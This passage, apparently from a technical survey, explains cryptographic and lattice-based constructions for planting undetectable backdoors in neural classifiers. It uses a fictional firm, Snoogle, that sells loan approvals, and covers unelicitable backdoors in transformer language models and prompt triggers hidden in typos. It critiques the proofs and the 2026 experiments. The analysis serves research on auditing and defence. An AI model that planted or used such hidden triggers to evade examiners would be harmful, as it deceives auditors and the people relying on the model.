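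### A check beside the classifier

The simplest version in the 2022 work uses no cryptography. Snoogle divides the input numbers into $n$ groups and picks a secret pattern of $n$ random bits, one per group. The backdoor opens if the count of non-negative numbers in every group is odd or even as that group's bit requires. A given input matches by accident with probability $2^{-n}$, and flipping at most one sign per group makes any input match. But anyone who reads the pattern in the weights or studies enough triggers can do the same.

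A signature check repairs this. Treat the input as three parts, $(w,y,\sigma)$, where $w$ is the content of the application, $y$ is a single bit that names the desired decision, and $\sigma$ is a stretch of $n$ bits that hardly matter, such as the last digits of various amounts. The backdoored classifier computes

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk,(w,y),\sigma)=\text{accept}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

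The check runs beside the original classifier and determines the output only when it accepts. The backdoor key is the signing key $sk$, which Snoogle keeps. For a customer, Snoogle signs the pair $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into the unimportant bits, changing at most $n+1$ bits in all. The signature doesn't work for the cousin because the cousin's application has a different $w$.

The input must have room for the signature, which a form with five numbers probably does not. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with a lowest-order bit, and commonly used signatures take up only a few hundred to a few thousand bits. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements this backdoor in image classifiers, with the message and its signature hidden in the pixels.

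The proof of black-box undetectability shows that an examiner who could detect the backdoor could be used to forge signatures. The classifiers $h$ and $\tilde h$ agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so an examiner who can tell them apart must sometimes submit an input that has one. A forger who knows only $vk$ can train an honest classifier, let the examiner query it, and run $\mathrm{Verify}$ on each query until one passes. That query contains a forged signature. The forger finds one with probability at least equal to the examiner's advantage, so the advantage must be negligible if the signature scheme is secure.

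The forger in this argument already has the verification key, so giving the examiner the full description of $\tilde h$ does not help it find an input on which the two classifiers differ. The description may still help the examiner notice the check.

The construction wraps a finished classifier, so it works with any training algorithm. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. Most other limits on reverse-engineering require either much stronger assumptions or a much more specialized kind of network.

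### Why old triggers do not help to make new ones

Suppose the bank's fraud department collects a thousand triggers from Snoogle's customers. A backdoor is *non-replicable* if these do not help anyone make another. Goldwasser and colleagues define this by comparing two kinds of attacker. Both have the backdoored classifier, but only the first can request triggers for inputs it chooses. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that the classifier decides differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, some efficient attacker of the second kind does at least as well, up to a negligible difference.

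The definition has to be a comparison because ordinary classifiers already have *adversarial examples*, inputs changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. A flat requirement that nobody can find two nearby inputs that the classifier labels differently would fail even without a backdoor. The definition must also stop the attacker from reusing triggers it has received, since it could pair one with a nearby input that the classifier handles normally and present the pair as new. The published rule bars received triggers only from the second place in the pair. It needs to bar them from the first as well, because otherwise an attacker can submit $x$, receive $x'$, and return the same two inputs in reverse order.

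With that repair, the proof can have the attacker without triggers generate its own key pair and replace the classifier's verification key with the new one. It then runs the other attacker on the altered classifier, using the new signing key to produce every trigger that attacker requests. The other attacker returns two nearby inputs that receive different decisions. Neither contains a fresh valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so both decisions come from the ordinary classifier inside. The original backdoored classifier therefore also gives different decisions on these two inputs, and the first attacker has found them without seeing any real triggers.

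Non-replicability creates a problem for anyone who certifies classifiers as robust. Suppose an ideal training algorithm produces a classifier with no adversarial examples, and Snoogle adds a signature check to it. Every input with room for a signature then has an adversarial example close by, but nobody without the signing key can find one. A certifier who searches for adversarial examples will find none in either the original classifier or the backdoored one.

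The same property makes the check useful to honest developers. Ngo and colleagues propose it as a watermark, so that an owner can prove a stolen model is theirs by showing that it answers signed inputs in a prearranged way. They also use it to give correct predictions only to users who hold a key, and to identify which user leaked a model. Fine-tuning does not remove the watermark, because the check is separate from the trained weights, but training a new copy on the model's ordinary outputs does.

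### A network that gradient descent cannot change

The bank may hope to damage the backdoor by training the network a little further on its own data. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. If a small change has no effect, the weight doesn't change.

Further training usually leaves the weights of a signature check unchanged. The bank's data contain no valid signatures, so the check rejects every example. If it ends in a threshold unit or in one that outputs zero for negative totals, small changes to its weights leave its output at zero, so training adjusts only the rest of the network.

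Goldwasser and colleagues prove something more general. Any network $N$ of depth $d$ can be rewritten, in time proportional to its size, as a network $N'$ that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves exactly as it is, whatever the loss function. $N'$ has depth $d+1$ and is about three times as large. It consists of three copies of $N$ whose outputs, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, go to a majority vote:

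$$\text{output } 1 \text{ if } v_1+v_2+v_3\ge \tfrac32,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Changing one weight inside a copy can alter that copy's output, but the other two outvote it. A small enough change to one weight of the vote also has no effect, because the copies agree, so their sum is either 0 or 3 and the threshold can lie anywhere in between. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is therefore zero on every input. Gradient descent uses only these derivatives, so it leaves the weights unchanged.

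The theorem has limited force in practice. The proof needs copies that output 0 or 1, and a network with a hard yes-or-no output provides almost no gradient to train on even before it is copied. Practitioners avoid this problem by training on a smooth score, and a bank could do the same by opening up $N'$ and averaging the scores of the three copies. The proof also doesn't cover common penalties on the size of the weights, because they act on the weights directly and not through the network's output. It doesn't cover changes to several weights at once either, since errors in two copies can change the majority vote. And most engineers would be suspicious of a network in which no weight moves during further training. The theorem does show that a network's behaviour does not determine how it responds to further training, so the bank cannot count on a few rounds of gradient descent to remove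 a backdoor it has not found.

### Finding the lock and finding the key

Nothing so far hides the check from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that such a reader may discover the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) calls the check easy to find by inspection. That is plausible for a circuit added to a small classifier, but it is a judgement about examiners' skill, and no theorem backs it. For some lattice-based signature schemes, the check fits into a network only four layers deep. Goldwasser and colleagues think such a check looks more like a naturally trained network than a general-purpose check would, though they could not prove this.

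Suppose the bank's examiner finds the check and fully understands it, including the signature scheme, the verification key, which bits of the application hold the signature, and what happens when the check accepts. The bank then knows that its classifier has a backdoor. It can run $\mathrm{Verify}$ on its archive to identify every customer who ever used a trigger. It can also remove the check from the network and keep the rest.

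The examiner still cannot produce a single trigger, because that would require forging a signature. Further study of the network will not help, because the weights contain $vk$ but not $sk$.

An auditor can find the signature check that guards a backdoor without finding an input that triggers it. Reading the weights can reveal the check, and for this construction that is enough evidence to act on. Methods that search for bad behaviour by trying inputs, however cleverly they choose them, need to find a trigger. If an auditor accepts that a model is dangerous only after seeing it misbehave, Snoogle's classifier will pass, even though a competent reader of the weights could have identified it as dangerous.

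In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks of this kind into transformer-based language models by compiling cryptographic functions into model modules, according to Eggen and colleagues. The resulting backdoors are *unelicitable*: no polynomial-time adversary can bring out the hidden behaviour, even with white-box access. This defeats any defence that provokes the bad behaviour and then trains the model not to show it.

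Unelicitability prevents an examiner from finding inputs that trigger the backdoor, but it does not guarantee that the backdoor itself is hidden. Eggen and colleagues point out that the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability. An examiner may still be able to tell a backdoored transformer from an honest one by its weights, since compiled weights need not resemble trained ones. The construction shows that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can contain a backdoor that examiners can't trigger even if they detect it, but not that the backdoor can be hidden from them.

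### Hiding the lock with obfuscation

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. They considered obfuscating the classifier but judged the guarantees of iO too weak, and a backdoored classifier does behave differently from a clean one on any input containing a trigger.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues got around this in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) by changing both the lock and the reference distribution. They assume that honest firms train a network by any method they like, then obfuscate it before releasing it. Snoogle does the same but inserts a backdoor just before the obfuscation. Detecting the backdoor then means telling Snoogle's obfuscated network from an honest firm's.

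iO works on Boolean circuits, so the network has to become a circuit and afterwards a network again. The first conversion cuts every input number down to its first $k$ binary digits and replaces the arithmetic with logic gates. It requires the network to be *$L$-Lipschitz*, meaning that its output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input. The error from cutting the digits is then at most $L/2^k$. With $L=10$ and $k=30$ it is below one part in a hundred million.

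Converting the circuit back into a network is harder, because an ordinary network's output varies continuously with its input, while binary digits jump. Just below one half, a number begins 0.0111 in binary, and at one half it begins 0.1000. A continuous network must misread the digits of some inputs near such a jump. Kalavasis and colleagues adapt a technique from complexity theory and have the network evaluate the circuit at $2n+1$ slightly shifted copies of the input, where $n$ is now the number of input numbers. They show that at least $n+2$ of the copies lie safely away from any jump. These are a majority, so the median of all the results falls within the range of the correct ones.

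Between the two conversions, Snoogle adds a lock with two parts. The leading digits of the application are its content, and the trailing digits hold the trigger. The circuit switches to an output of Snoogle's choice only if both of these hold:

- the trailing digits contain a seed $s$ for which $G(s)$ equals a stored value, where $G$ is a pseudorandom generator;
- they also contain a valid signature on the leading digits.

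If the first $k'$ binary digits of each number stay fixed, a trigger changes each number by at most $2^{-k'}$. For $k'=20$, that is about a millionth of the full scale.

### Why the lock needs both parts

To explain the generator, Kalavasis and colleagues first describe a lock that doesn't work. Snoogle could store a logical formula and have the backdoor open for any assignment that satisfies it. If no assignment does, the backdoor never opens, and the circuit is equivalent to a clean one. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, so it might seem that no examiner could tell whether the backdoor can ever open.

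The mistake is to rely on worst-case hardness. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can correctly decide satisfiability for every formula. But undetectability requires every efficient examiner to fail on the formula Snoogle used, and for any satisfiable formula, a trivial examiner with a satisfying assignment written into it succeeds. Snoogle needs to choose locks at random in a way that makes locks with a key look like locks without one.

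A pseudorandom generator provides one, and the proof then follows the same three steps as the proof for the obfuscated loan programs in the previous section. An examiner can gain an advantage only by attacking the generator or the obfuscator.

A signature check alone could not hide the backdoor this way. Valid signatures exist for every genuine verification key, so a circuit with only a signature check is never equivalent to a clean one, and iO's guarantee does not apply to the pair. The generator alone would make the backdoor undetectable but replicable, since anybody who sees the seed in one trigger can copy it into another application. Adding the signature restores the limit of one customer per trigger.

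Kalavasis and colleagues add that non-replicability depends on the obfuscation, because without it anyone reading the network would see the secret signing key. This seems to be a slip, since their circuit contains only the public key. Someone who broke the obfuscation would find the signature check but still couldn't produce the valid signature needed to activate the backdoor.

Moitra, Mossel and Sandon had already combined iO with signatures in 2021 to construct a different kind of fraudulent model. It is correct on its training data and wrong on everything else, yet no efficient examiner can distinguish it from a model that has learned the task. Snoogle's model is more useful to a criminal because it still performs its task.

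Text has no trailing digits, so a language model's trigger must be hidden another way. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that bits can be hidden in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, and illustrate this with a pattern of deliberate typing errors. The released network contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and it switches to the malicious one when a prompt hides the right seed. They omit the signature, so anyone who extracts the seed from one prompt can use it in others. They leave the definition of a non-replicable backdoor for text to later work.

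### Obfuscated models as the honest standard

Like the proof for the obfuscated loan programs, this one compares the backdoored network only with honest networks that also contain obfuscated circuits. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this makes the honest models contrived. Because iO covers only circuits of equal size, an honest firm must also pad its circuit to the size of one with a backdoor. In the language-model version, the padding must be large enough to fit a second language model.

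Kalavasis and colleagues anticipate the general objection and argue that honest firms have good reasons to obfuscate. A firm that releases plain weights reveals its methods and perhaps some of its training data. Software companies already ship programs as binaries for similar reasons. They suggest that, with a good obfuscator, an AI company could let customers run its models on their own hardware without revealing more than it does by answering queries.

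This is a reasonable account of why a firm might want obfuscation, but it overstates what iO guarantees. Only a virtual black box would reveal nothing beyond the answers, and iO does not guarantee one. The bank can also still insist on seeing the network as it was before obfuscation. If Snoogle agrees, the bank is back to looking for a signature check in readable weights, though it would also learn something about Snoogle from a refusal. The theorem therefore matters in practice only where customers accept obfuscated models as normal.

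The other main objection is that the approach requires too much computation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) dismisses it in one line because iO remains impractical. In the iO constructions described earlier, the security parameter must exceed $n^{1/c}$ for a program with $n$ input bits. The colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.2 million bits at eight bits per number. With $c=1/4$, the security parameter would have to exceed roughly $2\times10^{24}$, and the obfuscated circuit would be even larger.

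Kalavasis and colleagues themselves describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". They suggest that heuristic obfuscation might work in practice, but it has no security proof, so an examiner may be able to undo it and find the backdoor. They leave open whether a tool weaker than iO could provably hide the check. They also expect that modified backdoors could get past simple defences such as adding noise to the input, which would scramble the trailing digits.

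## Backdoors hidden in random weights

The obfuscated backdoor goes unnoticed only where honest firms also obfuscate their networks. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues had already built two backdoors that don't depend on this practice. Both hide in networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. Snoogle runs the bank's chosen training algorithm on the bank's data and cheats only when generating the random numbers. If certain problems are as hard as researchers believe, no efficient examiner can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with access to every weight and all the training data.

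### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht introduced *random Fourier features* in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify a new case by its similarity to past cases. Their network computes many random wave-like features of an input, and inputs that lie close together get similar features. Training then only has to find weights for the features that separate one class from the other. For an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers, the classifier with $m$ features is

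$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of $d$ independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The inner product $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. We can picture each feature as a hand on a dial that has made $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i$ turns. The cosine is the hand's horizontal position. The sign of the weighted sum gives the decision, $+1$ or $-1$.

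Training adjusts only the $w_i$. The $g_i$ and $b_i$ keep their random starting values, so the first layer of an honestly trained network is entirely random. Snoogle can train the $w_i$ by any efficient method. The proof requires only that the weighted sum does not come too close to zero on the inputs Snoogle wants to flip.

### Gaussian noise with a hidden period

Snoogle needs numbers that pass for Gaussian noise but contain a secret pattern. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang supplied the basis for them in 2021 with *Continuous Learning With Errors* (CLWE), a version of learning with errors that uses real numbers. An examiner receives many pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a list of $d$ standard Gaussian numbers. Either every $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to $y$, or

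$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1$$

Here $s$ is a secret unit vector, the same for all pairs, and $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt d$. The error $e$ is a small Gaussian number, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The problem is to decide which kind of pairs the examiner has.

Suppose we keep only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ lies very close to $\tfrac12$, and write $\omega=\gamma s$. The remaining vectors look like Gaussian noise, but each one's inner product with $\omega$ is almost exactly a half-integer, such as $-\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac32$. They lie on thin parallel layers perpendicular to the secret direction, which is why researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". With $d=100$ and $\gamma=20$, the layers are 0.05 apart, so about 40 lie within one standard deviation of the centre.

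Anyone who looks along the secret direction sees the layers. From almost any other direction they blur into a bell curve, because the variation in the remaining directions is much larger than the gaps between layers. The variance along the secret direction is almost exactly 1, as it would be without a backdoor, so a search for directions with unusual variance misses it. Trying directions one at a time is also infeasible, because in 100 dimensions a guess has to fall within about a twentieth of a radian of the secret direction, and covering all directions that finely takes more than $10^{100}$ guesses.

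### One vector that flips every feature

Snoogle draws the $g_i$ from the pancake distribution and keeps $\omega$ as the backdoor key. To change a decision, it adds $\omega$ to the input. Feature $i$ becomes

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)+2\pi\langle g_i,\omega\rangle\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

because $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ is close to a whole number of turns plus half a turn. Whole turns leave the hand where it was, and the half turn reverses its horizontal position. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, whatever the $w_i$ are.

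In an example with two features and two input numbers, the key is $\omega=(2,2)$, the applicant's original input is $x=(0.4,\,0.2)$, and the input with the trigger is $x+\omega=(2.4,\,2.2)$.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $g_i$ | $(0.5,\ 0.25)$ | $(-0.9,\ 0.65)$ |
| $b_i$ | $0.85$ | $0.43$ |
| $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ | $1.5$ | $-0.5$ |
| Turns for $x$ | $1.10$ | $0.20$ |
| Cosine for $x$ | $0.809$ | $0.309$ |
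| Turns for $x+\omega$ | $2.60$ | $-0.30$ |
| Cosine for $x+\omega$ | $-0.809$ | $-0.309$ |

Suppose training produced $w=(-0.6,\,0.8)$. The sum for $x$ is $-0.485+0.247=-0.238$, so the bank refuses the loan. For $x+\omega$ it is $+0.238$, so the bank approves it. If the random weights had no backdoor, their two inner products with $\omega$ would be unrelated, and adding $\omega$ would change each feature differently instead of reversing the sign of both.

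The half turns need not be exact. If $\langle g_1,\omega\rangle$ were 1.52, the first cosine would be $-0.729$ and the sum would still be positive (0.190). With thousands of features, such errors can add up, so Snoogle has to make the layers thin enough to keep the total error below the size of the sum.

In this example the key is much larger than the applicant's own numbers. To make triggers less conspicuous, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the pattern in a small random subset of the coordinates and fill the rest with ordinary Gaussian numbers. In a photograph with 150,528 numbers, for instance, the key could affect only 388 of them, about the square root. This weakens the guarantee of undetectability, because the difficulty of detection then comes from a problem in 388 dimensions instead of 150,528.

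The affected numbers also still change by about 2 each, on the scale where the weights have variance 1. A change that large would usually push a pixel value outside its range of 0 to 1. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) points out that the construction therefore assumes inputs are continuous and remain meaningful inputs to the model after the change.

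### From an examiner to a lattice algorithm

The proof of undetectability turns a successful examiner into an algorithm for lattice problems:

1. Suppose someone has vectors that are either Gaussian noise or pancakes. They can use the vectors as a first layer, train the $w_i$ in the normal way and give the network to the examiner. Noise produces an honest network and pancakes produce a backdoored one, so the examiner's verdict reveals which vectors they had.
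2. Someone with CLWE pairs can keep the vectors whose $z$ is near $\tfrac12$. If the pairs contain a secret, the result is pancakes. If $z$ is random, the result is plain Gaussian noise. So the examiner also solves CLWE.
3. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE gives an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice.

The last step links average-case hardness to worst-case hardness, as Ajtai's result does. Collins and colleagues report that Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and others have since reduced ordinary learning with errors directly to CLWE, so the argument no longer needs a quantum algorithm. The recent lattice attacks don't contradict the assumption here, which concerns lattices without extra algebraic structure and rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

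The training data and knowledge of how Snoogle trained the $w_i$ don't help the examiner, because the first step works for any data and any training method. Snoogle can even publish its random numbers, since the examiner can already read them in the first layer. But an examiner with unlimited time could find the layers by searching all directions.

### A variant with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero. The network approves an application if the average of its features exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

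$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max(0,\langle g_i,x\rangle)>\tau$$

In an honest network the $g_i$ are again standard Gaussian. Snoogle draws them with slightly more variance along one secret direction $\nu$, a vector of length 1 with few non-zero entries. Their covariance matrix becomes $I+\theta\nu\nu^{\top}$, where $\theta$ is the extra variance. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, misses $\nu$ because the extra variance is too small to stand out from the chance fluctuations of a limited sample. An exhaustive search through sparse directions could still find it, but no efficient method is known for deciding whether such a direction exists, a problem called the detection version of *sparse principal component analysis* (sparse PCA).

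The trigger adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input. If $\theta=1$, $\lambda=2$ and the input has length 1 and is nearly orthogonal to $\nu$, the trigger raises the variance of $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ from 1 to $1+4\times2=9$ and the average feature from 0.40 to 1.20. With a threshold between these two averages, the trigger turns a refusal into an approval. It can't do the reverse.

The example is too simple to be much of a threat. Because the network gives every feature equal weight, its output depends almost entirely on the length of the input. Adding any vector of length 2 at right angles to the input would raise the average to 0.89 even in a network without a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise the design and meant it mainly to show that their method works for more than one kind of network.

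Its security rests on the *planted clique* conjecture. If each pair among a million points is joined with probability one half, the largest group in which every point is joined to every other will have a few dozen members. If someone then picks 100 points and joins them all to each other, an exhaustive search would reveal the group, but nobody knows an efficient way to detect it. The conjecture is that no efficient method exists when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points. Unlike CLWE, this problem has no known reduction from worst-case lattice problems.

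The resulting guarantee is also weaker. Eggen and colleagues note that the examiner's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. An examiner with many independently backdoored networks might therefore be able to combine small advantages into a useful one.

### What the backdoor is worth

Both constructions apply to networks with one hidden layer whose features are never trained. Developers usually start from random weights and then train every layer. Once training changes the $g_i$, their inner products with $\omega$ drift away from half-integers, and the proof no longer applies. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors could survive this training.

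Snoogle tampers only with the randomness, so proof that it ran the right algorithm on the right data does not protect the bank. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself or generate them jointly with Snoogle. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this solves the problem only if the bank needs nothing from Snoogle but its computers. If Snoogle also designs the training, the bank has no agreed algorithm to check against.

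The key is also easy to expose. Every trigger adds the same vector, so a customer who knows both the original application and the altered one can subtract them and sell the key to others. A signature-based backdoor avoids this problem. If a customer is refused and then reapplies with a trigger, someone at the bank could do the same subtraction, then confirm the backdoor by checking whether the key's inner product with every $g_i$ is near a half-integer. For 1,200 honest features, the chance that every inner product falls within 0.1 of a half-integer is below $10^{-800}$. Collins and colleagues raise the related risk that, in Snoogle, the same offset could show up repeatedly in the bank's logs.

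A more basic objection is that anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the cosine network than the backdoor provides, an observation Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor's "strength", which compares what the key holder can do with what an efficient outsider can do, is therefore below one.

The likely reason is that the key is long, with a length of about 39 for the photograph. A shift of length 1 in any direction chosen without the key moves each hand by a random amount, typically about one turn. That is usually enough to make the new decision close to a coin toss, even if the shift changes only one input number. An outsider who tries a few random shifts of length 1 will often find one that works, and it will be far smaller than Snoogle's change.

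Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their triggers need much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples, which they put at around $\sqrt d$. But that figure comes from theorems that give an upper limit on how far a typical input can be from any classifier's boundary, and a particular classifier can have much closer adversarial examples. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, but Snoogle would find it hard to charge for a service that customers could provide for themselves.

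### The 2026 implementation

In September 2026 Collins and colleagues published an implementation of the cosine backdoor that uses only standard scientific Python software. Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, 1,200 features and a key that affected 10 of the input numbers. The backdoored classifier was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for one without the backdoor, so neither was very accurate.

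Adding the real key changed 86.9% of the decisions. The theorem predicts a rate close to 100%, and Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to layers that were too thick for the number of features. With thinner layers, the rate rose to at least 99.8%. A random fake key changed about 49% of the decisions in both cases. Collins and colleagues correctly present this as evidence that the backdoor responds only to its own key, but it also supports Christ and Gunn's objection, because an outsider needs only a couple of attempts if a random vector works about half the time.

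They compared backdoored and honest classifiers with six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, and found no significant differences. They also ran one weight test and one output test at ten settings, with up to 128 input numbers and 40 secret coordinates, and again found none. They had expected detection to become easier as the secret spread over more coordinates, but the lattice argument suggests the opposite, because the difficulty it relies on comes from the number of secret coordinates.

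These results are weak evidence of undetectability. To find out whether the output tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues ran them on pairs of honest classifiers and found no differences there either. This only checks for false alarms, so a test that never detects anything would also pass. Checking sensitivity requires a difference that the test ought to catch. None of the tests was a lattice algorithm, the most obvious kind of attack to try at such small sizes. Collins and colleagues say they chose the sizes for convenience and do not claim that detection is hard there. The results do show that the mechanism works and can be built without cryptographic software.

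### The missing reference distribution

The proofs for random features depend on knowing the exact distribution of honest weights. The algorithm draws the first layer's weights from a Gaussian, so anyone who has Gaussian vectors can use them to build an honest network. Without a known distribution, the first step of the lattice argument fails.

In a network that learns in every layer, the final weights depend on the starting values, the data, the order of the examples and many small adjustments. Anyone with the data and enough computing power can sample from the distribution of these weights by training more networks, but nobody has a mathematical description of it. So nobody knows how to turn instances of a hard problem into weights that look exactly like honestly trained weights in one case and contain a backdoor in the other.

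It is unclear whether training makes a planted direction easier or harder to find. Trained weights already vary strongly along some directions because the network has learned features of its data. The planted direction might be hard to distinguish from these, or it might stand out to an examiner who knows which features to expect.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a more convenient reference distribution, but a bad choice makes undetectability trivial. Suppose every honest firm added a signature check to its classifiers and then deleted the signing key. If Snoogle added the same check but kept the key, its classifiers would have exactly the same distribution as the honest ones, so no examiner could tell them apart, even with unlimited time. A sensible bank would reject both, because a signature check serves no purpose in a loan classifier.

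### Two attempts on pre-trained image classifiers

In May 2026 two groups extended the sparse-PCA idea to already-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. One group has a proof but uses an artificial reference distribution, while the other uses the natural distribution without a proof.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* compares a backdoored classifier with a trained classifier that has Gaussian noise added to some of its weights. The noise gives those weights a known distribution, which training alone does not. The main theorem is that distinguishing the two classifiers is at least as hard as detecting a direction in sparse PCA. As with the ReLU network, the examiner's advantage tends to zero but need not be negligible.

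The argument for this reference is that the noise leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. If so, the noisy classifier has no backdoor, and any detector that flags it is wrong. But the proof covers only inputs on which the original classifier's top score exceeds the next highest by a sufficient margin, and inputs with a trigger may not be among them. The experiments suggest that the noise changes little on those inputs either. The triggers' success rates on the two classifiers differed by less than one percentage point, and the classifiers agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images.

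Eggen and colleagues object that weights with added noise no longer have a naturally occurring distribution. If a platform that distributes models could recognise the noise, it could refuse all models that have it, whether or not they contain a backdoor. This would affect few honest developers, who seldom have a reason to add noise to finished weights.

The attack's success was measured in experiments and is not part of the theorem on detection. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, average success rates ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored classifiers from noisy ones, although one reached 0.5 on two combinations. Each figure comes from only ten pairs of models.

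Measuring accuracy, a simpler test, would have worked better on some of these classifiers. On a dataset of house numbers, the average accuracy of one convolutional network, ResNet-18, fell from 94.3% to 85.2% with the backdoor, while noise alone left it at 94.3%. An efficient examiner could use this difference to tell many of these pairs apart, so the theorem's guarantee did not yet hold for those classifiers. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as networks grow without limit and gives no figure for a network of a particular size. The test would be less useful on the vision transformers, whose accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points on average.

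Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored classifiers with ordinarily trained ones, which is closer to what a bank would want to know. They conjecture that no practical test can detect the backdoor if the examiner has no clean copy of the model and can't train one. Their secret direction comes from what the network has learned about two classes of image, and they acknowledge that an examiner could estimate it. They therefore can't rely on the hardness of sparse PCA, which requires a random secret.

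The experiments covered 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes. The backdoored classifiers assigned between 85% and 100% of triggered images to the class the attacker wanted. Clean classifiers made the same mistake on between almost 0% and 96% of these images, so the backdoor's effect varied widely. It raised the rate from almost 0% to 89% for one pair of white blood cell types, but only from 96% to 100% for one pair of tissue classes, where an attacker could have done almost as well without changing the weights.

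Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct triggers, failed to identify the backdoor in any of the 16 cases. The failure of one detector is little support for a conjecture about every practical test. Eggen and colleagues expect a proof to require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which they call an open problem.

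## Statistically undetectable backdoors in deep networks

The cosine backdoor hides only from examiners with limited computing time, and outsiders can easily get better results than its key gives. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor that, under the right conditions, has neither weakness and works in networks with many layers. Its weights are statistically close to those of a network without a backdoor, so even unlimited computing time barely helps an examiner. Its key changes the input while leaving the output almost the same, whereas the cosine backdoor's key changes the output through a small change to the input.

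### Conditions on the network

The network receives a list of $n$ numbers, and its first layer turns them into a shorter list of $m$ numbers. The construction has three requirements:

- The first layer is an $m$-by-$n$ matrix $A$ of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and training never changes it.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

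Developers have a good reason to use such a first layer, because it reduces the data's dimension while approximately preserving distances. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that a random projection does this for any modest collection of points, provided the points are chosen independently of the projection matrix.

For the second requirement, let $g$ stand for all the later layers together. There must be positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that, for any two lists $u$ and $v$,

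$$c\,\|u-v\|\le\|g(u)-g(v)\|\le C\,\|u-v\|$$

The proof requires that any two inputs with close outputs were already close after the first layer, so it doesn't depend on what the later layers learned. ReLU units violate this condition because they turn every negative total into zero. "Leaky" ReLU units, which multiply negative totals by a small number such as 0.01, satisfy it. No later layer may shorten the list of numbers it receives, since that would give some different lists the same output. This excludes Snoogle's loan classifier, which ends in a single number. It allows *embedding* networks, which turn an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists.

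The third requirement is needed because collisions are easy to find when inputs can be any real numbers. The equation $Ax=0$ has more unknowns than equations, so ordinary algebra gives a nonzero solution, and adding it to any input leaves the output unchanged. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) points out that inputs must be both bounded and whole numbers. An attacker could scale the solution down to fit the bound if fractions were allowed, or scale it up until rounding to whole numbers hardly mattered if there were no bound.

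### Colliding pairs and backdoor strength

Two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ are a *$\delta$-colliding pair* for a network $M$ if $\|M(x')-M(x)\|\le\delta$. The backdoor key is a secret list $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, for which $Az$ is tiny. Since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$, adding $z$ to any input $x$ barely changes $Ax$, so $x$ and $x+z$ collide.

The *strength* of the backdoor compares the best collision an outsider can find with the worst one the key produces:

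$$\frac{\text{smallest } \|M(x')-M(x)\| \text{ that an efficient outsider can reach}}{\text{largest } \|M(x+z)-M(x)\| \text{ over all inputs } x}$$

A strength above 1 means that the key holder can do something no efficient outsider can.

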